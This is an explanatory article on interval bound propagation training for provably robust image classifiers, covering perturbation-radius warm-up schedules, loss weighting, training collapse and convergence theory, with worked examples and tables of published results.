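# Long warm-up schedules and epoch counts in interval bound propagation training

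## What is interval bound propagation training?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a quick calculation can prove that small changes to an input will not alter the answer. Instead of a single value for each neuron, IBP computes a lower and an upper bound that enclose every value the neuron could take, and it trains the network on the worst outputs those bounds allow. Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev trained the first provably robust networks with interval bounds in 2018. Later that year, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, a DeepMind team (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used IBP to outperform more complex methods on most of the standard tests. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) points out that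 the leading methods still compute their bounds this way.

### What a robustness proof covers

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers usually cap the change with a perturbation radius, ε. Each input value (in an image, each colour channel of each pixel) may move up or down by at most ε, and all of them may move at once. The permitted inputs therefore fill a box centred on the original input. On images whose values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets every value shift by up to eight steps on the usual 256-level scale.

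A classifier can be tested by attacking it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss, while keeping it inside the box. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the network classifies every input in the box correctly. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten "eight" that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starting points, at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same box found a version that the network classified as a "two".

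A robustness proof rules this out for one image and one radius by showing that the correct class gets the highest score at every point in the box. It doesn't cover larger changes or, say, a rotated copy of the image, which usually lies far outside the box. Determining exactly whether the correct class scores highest throughout the box is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm avoids running times that can explode as the network grows. Kaulen and colleagues allow their exact verifier up to 1,000 seconds on a single image. IBP is a fast test that can prove the prediction is safe within the box, but if the test fails, the prediction may still be safe.

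### Pushing a box through the network

The networks in question alternate two kinds of operation. An affine layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. A ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. IBP describes each neuron's interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the bound width. At the input, μ is the image itself and every r equals ε. For an affine layer with weights W and biases b, the new centre and radius are

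μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The minus signs have to go because each incoming value may lie at either end of its interval, so the bound adds up the largest shift each one could cause. The ReLU step is simpler. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to the lower and upper bounds gives the new lower and upper bounds.

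For example, suppose a small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5. With ε = 0.1, each can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and its output is the second minus the first.

| Hidden neuron | Centre | Radius | Bounds before ReLU | Bounds after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] |
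| Second: x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |

Within these intervals, the output is lowest when the second neuron has its smallest value and the first has its largest, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The highest output is 1.2 − 0 = 1.2, so IBP returns [0.6, 1.2].

The true range is [0.8, 1.2]. An output of 0.6 would require the first neuron to equal 0.2, which needs x₁ = 0.6, and the second to equal 0.8, which needs x₁ = 0.4, so no single input can produce it. Each hidden neuron's interval is exact on its own, but the output layer introduces an error by combining the two as though they could vary independently. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) write in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that layer-by-layer intervals lose "all relational information between variables".

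The input x₁ reaches the output along two paths, with a weight of −1 through the first neuron and +1 through the second. When both neurons are on, the two contributions cancel and x₁ has no effect on the output. IBP misses this cancellation because it takes the absolute values of the weights at each layer when it computes interval widths, so it counts both contributions in full. In a deeper network, the excess width from one layer becomes part of the input to the next, and the error accumulates.

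### From bounds to a training loss

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, known as a logit. To build a worst case, Gowal and colleagues set the correct class's logit to its lower bound and every other logit to its upper bound. If the correct class still comes out on top, the prediction is proved. Putting these worst-case logits into cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, gives the certified loss, which is an upper limit on the loss under any permitted change. The training objective mixes it with the ordinary loss:

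loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss)

With κ = 1 this is ordinary training, and with κ = 0 the network trains on the bounds alone. When ε = 0, the box shrinks to a point and the two losses are equal, so κ has no effect. Gowal and colleagues also fold the last affine layer into the comparison between classes by bounding the difference between two logits directly, which avoids one round of the looseness just described.

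The small network can serve as a two-class classifier. Let its output, minus a constant 0.7, be the correct class's lead over its rival. The lead at the original input is 0.3, and over the whole box it really runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the prediction is robust. IBP puts the lead between −0.1 and 0.5 and cannot prove it. For two classes, the cross-entropy at a lead of m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which gives three different numbers here:

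- ordinary loss, at a lead of 0.3: 0.554
- true worst-case loss, at a lead of 0.1: 0.644
- certified loss, at a lead of −0.1: 0.744

Suppose training lowers the first hidden neuron's bias from 0 to −0.2. That neuron's bounds before the ReLU become [−0.4, 0], so it outputs zero everywhere in the box, and IBP now computes the lead's range as [0.1, 0.5], which is exact. The certified loss drops from 0.744 to 0.644, while the ordinary loss and the smallest true lead stay the same. The network is no harder to fool than before, but its robustness is now easy to prove. The drawback is that the network can no longer use that neuron for inputs near this one.

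Training has a similar effect on larger networks. Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the width of the narrowest possible output bounds divided by the width of the IBP bounds, so 1 means IBP is exact. By this measure, the small network scored two-thirds before its bias changed. They estimated tightness for very small boxes around real images, using a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. After adversarial training, which feeds the network PGD-perturbed images and computes no bounds, tightness was 0.001 for a radius of 2/255 and 0.007 for 8/255. After IBP training, it was 0.80 and 0.98.

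Those gains came with lower accuracy on unperturbed images, which was 63.0% with IBP against 81.2% with adversarial training at the smaller radius, and 42.2% against 69.3% at the larger. Making interval bounds tight restricts which weights a network can use, and excludes some that classify images well.

Gowal and colleagues ran a solver that needs far more computation than IBP on networks already trained with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, interval bounds alone left 68.44% of test images without a proof of robustness, and the solver reduced that only to 67.96%. At 2/255, it reduced the share from 55.88% to 49.98%. After IBP training, the interval bounds were thus nearly as good as the solver's at the larger radius, but less so at the smaller one.

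### Why each step is cheap

IBP multiplies by each weight matrix twice, once for the centres and once for the radii, so computing the bounds takes about as long as two ordinary forward passes. If κ is above zero, the ordinary loss needs a separate forward pass, because ReLUs shift the centres away from the ordinary activations. In the example, the first hidden neuron began with the interval [0, 0.2], whose centre is 0.1, but its value at the original input was 0.

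IBP adds a fixed overhead to training that does not grow with the number of classes, and it requires no search. Every step is differentiable, so the usual gradient methods apply unchanged. When Gowal and colleagues timed a small network, training with IBP took a little over twice as long per epoch as standard training.

### How researchers measure the results

In each training step, the network processes a batch of images, computes the loss and adjusts its weights. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The number of epochs determines how many images the network processes, but the number of weight updates also depends on the batch size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes about 31 steps with the 1,600-image batches that Gowal and colleagues used, and 391 steps with the 128-image batches that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) used in *Fast Certified Robust Training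 with Short Warmup*.

Two error rates describe the finished network. Standard error is the share of unperturbed test images that it misclassifies. Verified error is the share for which the verifier cannot prove that the prediction is correct throughout the given radius. An image can count towards verified error because the network misclassifies it even unperturbed, because some permitted change fools the network, or because the verifier was too weak or too slow to find a proof that exists. Verified error therefore depends partly on the verifier, and can overstate the true worst-case error but never understate it. Error measured with adversarial attacks can understate it, because an attack may fail to find a change that fools the network.

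Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 shows the ordering, with a standard error of 50.51%, an error of 65.23% under PGD attack, and a verified error of 67.96% with the compute-intensive solver. These error rates are high by the standards of ordinary image recognition. By comparison, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but has a verified error of 90% on ten equally common classes. Many papers report clean accuracy and certified accuracy, which are the complements of standard error and verified error.

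Most experiments use the same three datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual test radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 2/255, 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs, 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 1/255 |

The MNIST radii are much larger than the others because the digits are nearly black and white, so a pixel can change by a third of the full range and the digit stays legible. The training radius may also be larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues got their best MNIST result at a test radius of 0.3 by training at 0.4, and on CIFAR-10 they trained at a radius 10% larger than the test radius.

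The usual network is CNN-7, which Kaulen and colleagues call the "de facto standard" for comparing these methods. It has seven layers: five convolutional layers (affine layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image) with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, and an output layer for the class scores. The largest of the three models that Gowal and colleagues trained on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 had the same filter counts. On CIFAR-10 it had 17 million parameters and 230,000 hidden neurons, which was large for a provably robust network in 2018, though small for an image classifier now.

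Training a network of that size was slow, even though each step took only two or three times the usual computation. Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,200 epochs, raising ε slowly from zero to its target. Three years later, Shi and colleagues wrote that the best methods still needed hundreds or thousands of epochs to reach their best results, though each batch took about as much computation as in standard training.

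## How long were the early schedules, and what changed during them?

Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 3,200 epochs, more than half of them at less than the full perturbation radius. The radius stayed at zero for the first 160 epochs and increased over the next 1,600. As the radius increased, the weight on the ordinary loss (κ) decreased. The learning rate dropped twice, later in the run.

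Their appendix gives these durations in weight updates. At 31.25 updates per epoch, the full run of 100,000 updates comes to 3,200 epochs.

### One run, phase by phase

This is the plan for a test radius of 8/255, with a training radius 10% larger.

| Epochs | Updates | ε | κ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 160 | 0 to 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 160 to 1,760 | 5,000 to 55,000 | rises to 8.8/255 | falls to its final value | 0.001 |
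| 1,760 to 1,920 | 55,000 to 60,000 | 8.8/255 | final value | 0.001 |
| 1,920 to 2,880 | 60,000 to 90,000 | 8.8/255 | final value | 0.0001 |
| 2,880 to 3,200 | 90,000 to 100,000 | 8.8/255 | final value | 0.00001 |

The warm-up is ordinary training, so the loss does not penalise wide bounds. When the warm-up ends, the network is a normal image classifier.

During the ramp-up, ε grows a little with every update, taking about 5,700 updates, or 182 epochs, to rise by 1/255. This growth makes the certified loss harder to keep down. A larger box contains all the smaller ones, so if the weights stayed the same, raising ε could only loosen the bounds and increase the loss.

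With the original weights of the two-input classifier from the previous section, the lower bound on the correct class's lead is 0.3 − 4ε. As ε rises from 0 to 0.05 to 0.1, the bound drops from 0.3 to 0.1 to −0.1, and the certified loss rises from 0.554 to 0.644 to 0.744. Training has to offset this drop just to hold the certified loss steady, so a flat loss curve during the ramp-up can be a sign of progress.

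The objective stops changing after epoch 1,760, with 1,440 epochs left. Gowal and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, tenfold at epoch 1,920 and again at epoch 2,880. In all their runs, the first cut comes only after ε has reached its target. They don't explain this order, but the likely reason is that the weights have to keep moving while the loss is still changing, and a small learning rate would slow them down.

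In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained for 680 epochs at the full radius before first cutting the learning rate, compared with 160 in the original schedule. They introduced CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter bounds to IBP during the ramp-up, and retrained plain IBP as a baseline on a similar 3,200-epoch schedule. They credit the revised schedule, which also used a smaller batch, with an improvement of about one percentage point.

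Gowal and colleagues used a much shorter warm-up on MNIST, raising ε from 0 to as much as 0.4 in 10,000 updates, or about 17 epochs. At that pace, ε rises by 1/255 every 98 updates, almost 60 times faster than in the CIFAR-10 run.

### What κ does

Gowal and colleagues call the slow rise of ε necessary. They describe the κ schedule as less critical, but say it helps produce "more balanced models" that make fewer mistakes on unperturbed images. κ starts at 1 and falls linearly over the same updates in which ε rises. In the first version of their paper, κ ended at 1/2, a value they had not tuned much. For the later results, they tried final values of 0 and 1/2 and kept whichever worked better.

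If κ ends at 1/2, the certified loss has a weight of 5% when ε is a tenth of the way up and 25% at the halfway point. Early in the ramp, the box is therefore small and the loss computed from it has little weight. In the two-input classifier, if the network's weights stayed fixed while ε rose to 0.1, the combined loss would rise from 0.554 to 0.577 at halfway and 0.649 at the end. With κ at 0 throughout, it would rise from 0.554 to 0.644 at halfway and 0.744 at the end.

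Zhang and colleagues compared three κ schedules on the largest of the DeepMind network designs. With plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they got these results:

| κ during the ramp-up | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1/2 | 49.01% | 72.68% |
| 1 to 0 | 58.43% | 70.81% |
| 0 throughout | 59.41% | 71.22% |

Ending the schedule at 1/2 instead of 0 lowered standard error by more than nine points and raised verified error by less than two. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for. But on MNIST at a test radius of 0.3, the schedule ending at 1/2 had the lowest standard error and the lowest verified error.

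Zhang and colleagues tried eleven starting values of κ for each of three final values (1/2, 1/4 and 0). The starting value made less difference than the final value, which largely determined the balance between the two errors. They still recommend starting at 1 and ending at 0 as a safe default. If κ is 0 from the beginning, there is no ordinary loss to steady the training, and plain IBP can become unstable.

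### Why train above the tested radius?

A proof that covers every change up to 8.8/255 also covers every change up to 8/255, so training at the larger radius does not make the proof less valid. Gowal and colleagues used the larger radius because the resulting networks' robustness generalised better from the training images to new ones.

Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite problem, overfitting, when they trained and tested MNIST networks at the same small radius. At a radius of 0.1, the best of eight medium-sized networks trained with plain IBP had a verified error of 5.77%. A medium-sized network trained at 0.2 and tested at 0.1 reached 3.20%. The two experiments also used different schedules, so the radius may not explain the whole gap. Penalizing large weights was another remedy for the overfitting.

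Training with too large a radius reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. Gowal and colleagues' largest MNIST network misclassified 1.06% of unperturbed test images after training at a radius of 0.2, and 1.66% after training at 0.4.

The ramp ends at the training radius, so when that is larger than the test radius, ε passes the test radius before the ramp-up finishes. In the 3,200-epoch run, ε passed the test radius of 8/255 at about epoch 1,615, some 145 epochs before the end of the ramp-up. When an MNIST network is trained at 0.4 for a test radius of 0.3, ε passes the test radius three-quarters of the way up the ramp.

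### A ramp of 150 epochs or 1,600?

Published descriptions of the DeepMind schedule seem to contradict each other. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki et al., 2019) gives the length of the CIFAR-10 ramp-up as 150 epochs. Later comparisons list 3,200 total epochs for IBP, and the ramp-up in that run took 1,600.

Both figures are right, but they describe different runs. In the first version of their paper, Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs with batches of 50 images. An epoch then took 1,000 updates, so the conversion is easy:

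- warm-up: 10,000 updates, or 10 epochs
- ramp-up: 150,000 updates, or 150 epochs
- learning-rate cuts: after 200, 250 and 300 epochs

The 3,200-epoch run with batches of 1,600 first appeared in a revised version of the paper. That version's appendix mentions the 350-epoch run only in brackets, with a verified error at 8/255 about four percentage points higher than the long run's.

The long run trained for more epochs than the short run and processed nine times as many images, but it made fewer than a third as many weight updates, 100,000 against 350,000. During the ramp-up, the long run made 50,000 updates and the short run made 150,000. Using the 1,600-epoch ramp with a batch size of 50 would require 1.6 million updates while ε was rising, and neither version of the paper used that combination.

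One entry in the revised appendix is inconsistent. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it lists 2,200 epochs, a batch size of 50 and 100,000 updates. SVHN has about 73,000 training images, so 2,200 epochs in batches of 50 would take more than three million updates. A batch size of 1,600 fits the other two numbers. The listed 50 may be the number of images per core, since the team ran these experiments on 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and a batch of 1,600 split equally among them would give each core 50 images.

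### The schedules side by side

Two later papers used schedules of similar length. Kaidi Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, trained for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 800 on TinyImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 run had 900 "warmup" epochs, in the broader sense that includes the ramp-up. Zhaoyang Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, again trained for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

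In the table, the first three number columns count epochs. The column for updates covers the ramp-up only.

| Run | Warm-up | Ramp-up | Total | Batch size | Ramp-up updates | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, MNIST | 3 | 17 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 GPU |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, first version | 10 | 150 | 350 | 50 | 150,000 | – |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, revised | 160 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 50,000 | 32 TPU cores |
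| Gowal and colleagues, ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 8 | 80 | 160 | 1,024 | 100,000 | 32 TPU cores |
| Zhang and colleagues, MNIST, training radius 0.4 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 256 | 11,700 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, large network | 320 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,024 | 78,100 | 32 TPU cores |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, smaller networks | 10 | 120 | 200 | 128 | 46,900 | 1 GPU |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 900 with ramp-up | – | 2,000 | – | – | – |
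| Xu and colleagues, TinyImageNet | – | – | 800 | – | – | – |
| Lyu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 3,200 | – | – | – |

Among the four CIFAR-10 runs with complete figures, the ramp-up varies from 120 to 1,600 epochs, a factor of 13, but the number of updates in it varies by a factor of only about three. Zhang and colleagues trained their smaller networks on a single GPU with a 120-epoch ramp, which had nearly as many updates as the 1,600-epoch ramp on 32 TPU cores.

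Differences in dataset size also make epoch counts misleading to compare. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the 80-epoch ramp used roughly 102 million images, counting repeats, more than the 80 million used in the 1,600-epoch ramp on CIFAR-10.

On a given dataset, the number of epochs is the better guide to how much compute training takes, while the number of updates shows how often training could adjust the weights as the radius rose. Neither number fully describes how gradual a ramp is, because larger batches make updates less noisy and the learning rate also matters. The two MNIST schedules in the table have similar numbers of updates during the ramp-up, 10,000 and 11,700, even though one ramp lasts three times as many epochs as the other. When Zhang and colleagues moved plain IBP to the schedule with more epochs, plain IBP did one to two points worse, while CROWN-IBP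 improved at the largest radius.

### Linear and smoothed ramps

Gowal and colleagues describe a linear ramp, in which ε rises by the same amount at every update. DeepMind's released training code also includes a smoothed ramp, which Xu and colleagues adapted for their software library, auto_LiRPA. By default, the smoothed ramp follows a fourth-power curve for the first quarter of its length and then a straight line, with matching slopes where they meet.

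Those conditions fix the whole curve. Let s be the fraction of the ramp completed and m the fraction of the target radius reached at s = 1/4. A fourth-power curve that reaches m at that point has a slope there of 4m ÷ 1/4 = 16m. The line continues at this slope for the remaining three-quarters of the ramp and adds 12m. The total, 13m, has to equal 1, so m is 1/13, or about 7.7%. Written out in full:

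ε ÷ target = (4s)⁴ ÷ 13, for s up to 1/4

ε ÷ target = (16s − 3) ÷ 13, for s from 1/4 to 1

A linear ramp would have reached 25% of the target at the quarter mark. For an 80-epoch ramp to 8/255, the two compare as follows, with ε in units of 1/255:

| Epoch of the ramp | Linear | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 3.08 |
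| 60 | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| 80 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

For the first ten epochs of the smoothed ramp, the box is so small that training is close to an extended warm-up. ε doesn't pass 1/255 until epoch 23, compared with epoch 10 on the linear ramp. To catch up, ε rises 23% faster from epoch 20 onwards than on the linear ramp, the same pace as a linear ramp of 65 epochs.

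## What happens when the perturbation is raised too quickly?

When ε rises too fast, IBP training can break down. Sometimes the loss diverges, or the network gives nearly the same output for every image. In other runs the network classifies unperturbed images well, but its bounds stay too wide to prove any prediction robust. A fast ramp can also produce a somewhat worse network without any obvious failure.

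Zhang and colleagues write that "purely using IBP frequently leads to divergence", which they blame on loose bounds early in training. Published error rates exist for both collapse and missing proofs.

### Collapse to a constant answer

Gowal and colleagues give the evidence for their claim that ε must rise slowly in an appendix. They trained networks of three sizes on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a radius they chose to push IBP to its limit. Without the ε schedule, none of the networks learned, and the best accuracy was 11.35%. A network that always predicts "one" would get the same score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones. The experiment removes the ramp altogether, so it doesn't show how short a ramp can be.

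This kind of collapse can lower the certified loss. With its original weights, the two-input classifier from the earlier sections has a lead of at least 0.3 − 4ε. A classifier that ignores its input and scores both classes equally has a lead of 0 at every radius, so its certified loss stays at ln 2, or 0.693. Once ε passes 0.075, the original network has a higher certified loss than that. At ε = 0.1, switching off the first hidden neuron would give a lower certified loss than either classifier, but training has to find that solution.

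With ten classes, a network that scores them all equally has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. If a network's bounds allow every wrong class to outscore the correct one by 20, its certified loss is 22.2. Training can remove most of that loss just by shrinking the weights, which narrows the bounds but also erases the differences between images. A gradual ramp starts from a small box, where some of the network's predictions can still be certified and could be lost if it ignored the input.

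### Verified error stuck at 100%

Ordinary training left verified error at 100% in every setting that Morawiecki and colleagues tested, so the ramp-up has to bring it down. Their reimplementation of IBP followed the DeepMind schedule with the 150-epoch ramp. When they trained the largest network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, standard error soon fell to about 20%, but verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. By epoch 100, ε had already completed 60% of its increase.

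A medium-sized network trained at 8/255 never recovered. It finished with a standard error of 18.88%, an error of 48.32% under PGD attack, and a verified error of 100%. About half of the test images withstood the attack, but none could be verified as robust. Judged by standard error alone, the run would have looked successful. The ordinary loss always has at least half of the weight in this schedule, so it can keep standard error low while the certified loss improves little.

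Ramp speed alone doesn't explain these two cases. The largest network stalled at 4/255, but it reached a verified error of 65.89% at 8/255 on a ramp that raised ε twice as fast.

On MNIST, Morawiecki and colleagues trained the smallest network at ε = 0.4 and raised ε 2.5 times faster than in the original recipe, and plain IBP no longer converged. If the original ramp took 10,000 updates, the faster one would take 4,000, or fewer than seven epochs.

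### Penalizing wide bounds

Morawiecki and colleagues got both the stalled CIFAR-10 run and the fast MNIST run to make progress by adding one term to the loss:

loss = (usual IBP training loss) + (sum of squared bound widths over all layers)

The certified loss depends only on the bounds at the output, so its signal reaches each hidden layer through all the layers above it. The penalty acts directly on the widths of each layer's bounds and is zero during the warm-up.

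In the two-input network at ε = 0.1, the hidden neurons' bounds are each 0.4 wide before the ReLU and 0.2 and 0.4 wide after it, and the output's are 0.6 wide. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these widths, 0.88. Lowering the first neuron's bias to −0.2 narrows its bounds after the ReLU to zero and the output's to 0.4, which reduces the penalty to 0.64. The penalty therefore favours the same change that made the network easier to certify. It would also favour a network that ignores its input, since all the widths would then be zero, so the ordinary loss is still needed to prevent a collapse.

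Verified error fell much sooner with the penalty than with plain IBP. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was more than 20 percentage points lower, while standard error was similar. On SVHN at the same radius, the gap in verified error was about 20 points after 50 epochs and 10 after 100. Both methods used the schedule tuned for plain IBP.

To see why, the team tracked the total squared width in the hidden layers. When plain IBP trained successfully, this total stabilized even though nothing in the loss penalized it. With the penalty, it stabilized sooner and at values a few orders of magnitude lower. In the failed MNIST run, plain IBP never stabilized the widths.

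The plots show only that wide hidden bounds and failure occur together. Adding the penalty restored progress on an unchanged schedule, which is stronger evidence that the wide bounds are a cause. However, narrowing the bounds also restrains the weights, and that could steady training for other reasons. The result is still consistent with Gowal and colleagues' explanation that exploding bounds in the intermediate layers are the main reason to schedule ε carefully.

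By the end of training, most of the penalty's advantage had gone:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard error, plain IBP | Standard error, with penalty | Verified error, plain IBP | Verified error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Medium | 18.88% | 49.29% | 100% | 61.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 40.55% | 52.04% | 65.89% | 63.89% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Small | 2.62% | 7.24% | 20.74% | 21.31% |
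| MNIST, 0.4 | Medium | 1.66% | 1.91% | 17.50% | 16.53% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Large | 1.66% | 1.62% | 15.01% | 15.58% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Small | 26.60% | 36.10% | 60.87% | 53.97% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Medium | 36.58% | 21.55% | 55.95% | 54.32% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Large | 20.00% | 42.62% | 52.37% | 59.16% |

The penalty gave a lower verified error in five of the eight pairs but a higher standard error in six. Apart from the run that failed completely, the two methods are comparable. Morawiecki and colleagues suspect that their largest networks learned quickly and then overfitted for the rest of a long schedule.

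Their lowest verified error on CIFAR-10 was 60.12%, from the smallest network with the penalty. This is hard to reconcile with later work, because two years afterwards Shi and colleagues presented 65.03%, from a much larger network, as an improvement on the best published results. It is therefore safer to rely on comparisons between the two methods than on the absolute figures.

### When convergence can be proved

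Theory partly explains why it is hard to start training at a large radius. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved that, under strict conditions, IBP training can reach zero verified error on its training set.

Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and sorts inputs into two classes. The weights start at random values, and training changes only the first layer, in infinitely small steps, with ε fixed throughout. No two training inputs may be multiples of each other, even after permitted changes. For n training examples with d input values each, training succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if, up to constant factors,

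ε < δ²λ₀² ÷ (d^2.5 n⁴)

m ≥ [d^1.5 n⁴ δλ₀ ÷ (δ²λ₀² − ε d^2.5 n⁴)]²

A further upper limit on ε keeps most neurons from switching on or off during training. The published theorem has n³ in the radius condition, but the inequality in its proof gives n⁴. The quantity λ₀ comes from comparing, for each pair of examples, how their certified leads respond to changes in the weights. If λ₀ is well above zero, training can raise all the leads together, and the certified loss shrinks exponentially. If it is near zero, progress can be very slow.

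As ε approaches its limit, the required width goes to infinity. The proof works only if the certified loss falls far enough before the weights move too far from their starting values. The time available for this grows in proportion to √m, where m is the network's width. But when ε is above zero, the proof's estimate of the starting loss also grows with √m, because every extra neuron adds its own interval to the output. Widening the network adds more time than the larger starting loss requires only if ε is below the limit, so above it no width is enough for the proof to work. Ordinary training has no such limit, since at ε = 0 the estimated starting loss doesn't grow with the width.

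The guarantee covers only tiny radii. For the two MNIST digits in the team's experiments, d is 784 and n is about 11,000, so d^2.5 n⁴ exceeds 10²³. No possible value of λ₀ would bring the limit close to 0.1.

Wang and colleagues used IBP to train networks with one hidden layer to tell twos from fives, for 70 epochs at a fixed ε. At ε = 0.04, the error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fitted in the graphics card's memory. At larger radii, up to 0.2, the error was close to 50%, no better than guessing. IBP at a fixed ε can therefore fail even with one hidden layer, on an easy task, and at radii well below the usual 0.3 or 0.4.

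The team suspects that a large radius makes λ₀ very small. Wang (2022) includes the same analysis in a master's thesis, *Towards Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Improvement of Certified Robust Training*, and links the result to schedules more directly, writing that training can hardly start at a large fixed radius, so practitioners raise ε from zero.

The theorem doesn't cover a rising ε, and the experiments didn't test whether a ramp would have let the same networks train successfully. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so training may still succeed when they aren't met. Wang and colleagues leave ε schedules and deeper networks to future work.

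### Smooth and rough loss surfaces

A ramp relies on the assumption that weights that resist small perturbations are a good starting point for learning to resist larger ones. Shi and colleagues similarly describe the long ramp as a compute-heavy search for better initial weights. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines when the assumption holds.

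They bound how much one training step at the current ε lowers the certified loss at the target radius. For a suitable step size,

new target loss ≤ old target loss × (1 − μ cos²φ ÷ 2h)

Here μ is a positive constant, φ is the angle between the gradients of the loss at the current and target radii, and h measures how sharply the loss surface curves along the step. If the two gradients point the same way, cos²φ is 1. At an angle of 60° it is 0.25, so the guaranteed progress towards the target is a quarter as large. If the gradients are at right angles, there is no guaranteed progress. A large h also reduces the guaranteed progress.

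Lee and colleagues studied the roughness of the loss surface. On CIFAR-10, they raised ε to 8/255 over 120 epochs and measured how much the loss varied along each step and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. IBP's loss surface was smooth throughout. The surface was rougher for two methods with tighter bounds, the convex adversarial polytope (CAP) and a version of CROWN-IBP that used only its tighter bounds. These methods bound the network with sloping lines whose slopes shift as the weights change. IBP avoids that source of instability because its bounds on each ReLU are flat.

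The methods with tighter bounds had lower losses at the start of the ramp but lost this advantage as ε grew. On a shallow CIFAR-10 network, CAP had a lower verified error than IBP at 2/255 (48.50% against 55.39%), but at 8/255 it was worse (73.02% against 70.95%). Lee and colleagues conclude that methods with rougher loss surfaces overfit to small perturbations early in the ramp and then cannot adapt to large ones. They also designed a method with tight bounds and a smoother loss surface, which had lower verified errors than IBP at both radii (49.42% and 69.70%).

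Later work supports the emphasis on smoothness. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes smoothing the loss by averaging it over random changes to the weights. With this smoothing, training on the tighter DeepPoly bounds gave better results than training on IBP bounds.

This explains why IBP copes with a ramp better than some tighter methods do, but not why it needs a slow one. IBP had a smoother surface than CAP or CROWN-IBP, yet it still failed when Morawiecki and colleagues sped up the ramp. The angle φ may matter more here, because a network whose bounds widen quickly with ε could have very different gradients at small and large radii. However, Lee and colleagues compared kinds of bounds, not ramp lengths.

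### Outright failure or a somewhat worse network?

The evidence that training fails outright comes from networks that did not have batch normalization after every layer. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread. Gowal and colleagues removed the ramp on MNIST at a large radius, Morawiecki and colleagues shortened it for a small network, and Wang and colleagues trained shallow networks at a fixed ε.

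With batch normalization after every layer, plain IBP can train without collapsing on a much shorter ramp. Wang trained CNN-7 this way on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with one warm-up epoch and a 20-epoch ramp. Over five runs, verified error averaged 69.88%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so there was no sign of a collapse. With an 80-epoch ramp, average verified error fell to 67.01% and standard error fell from 58.72% to 53.80%. But the longer runs also spent 79 epochs at the full radius rather than 49, so the slower ramp may account for only part of the gain.

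## Why are interval bounds so loose at the start, and why do neurons die?

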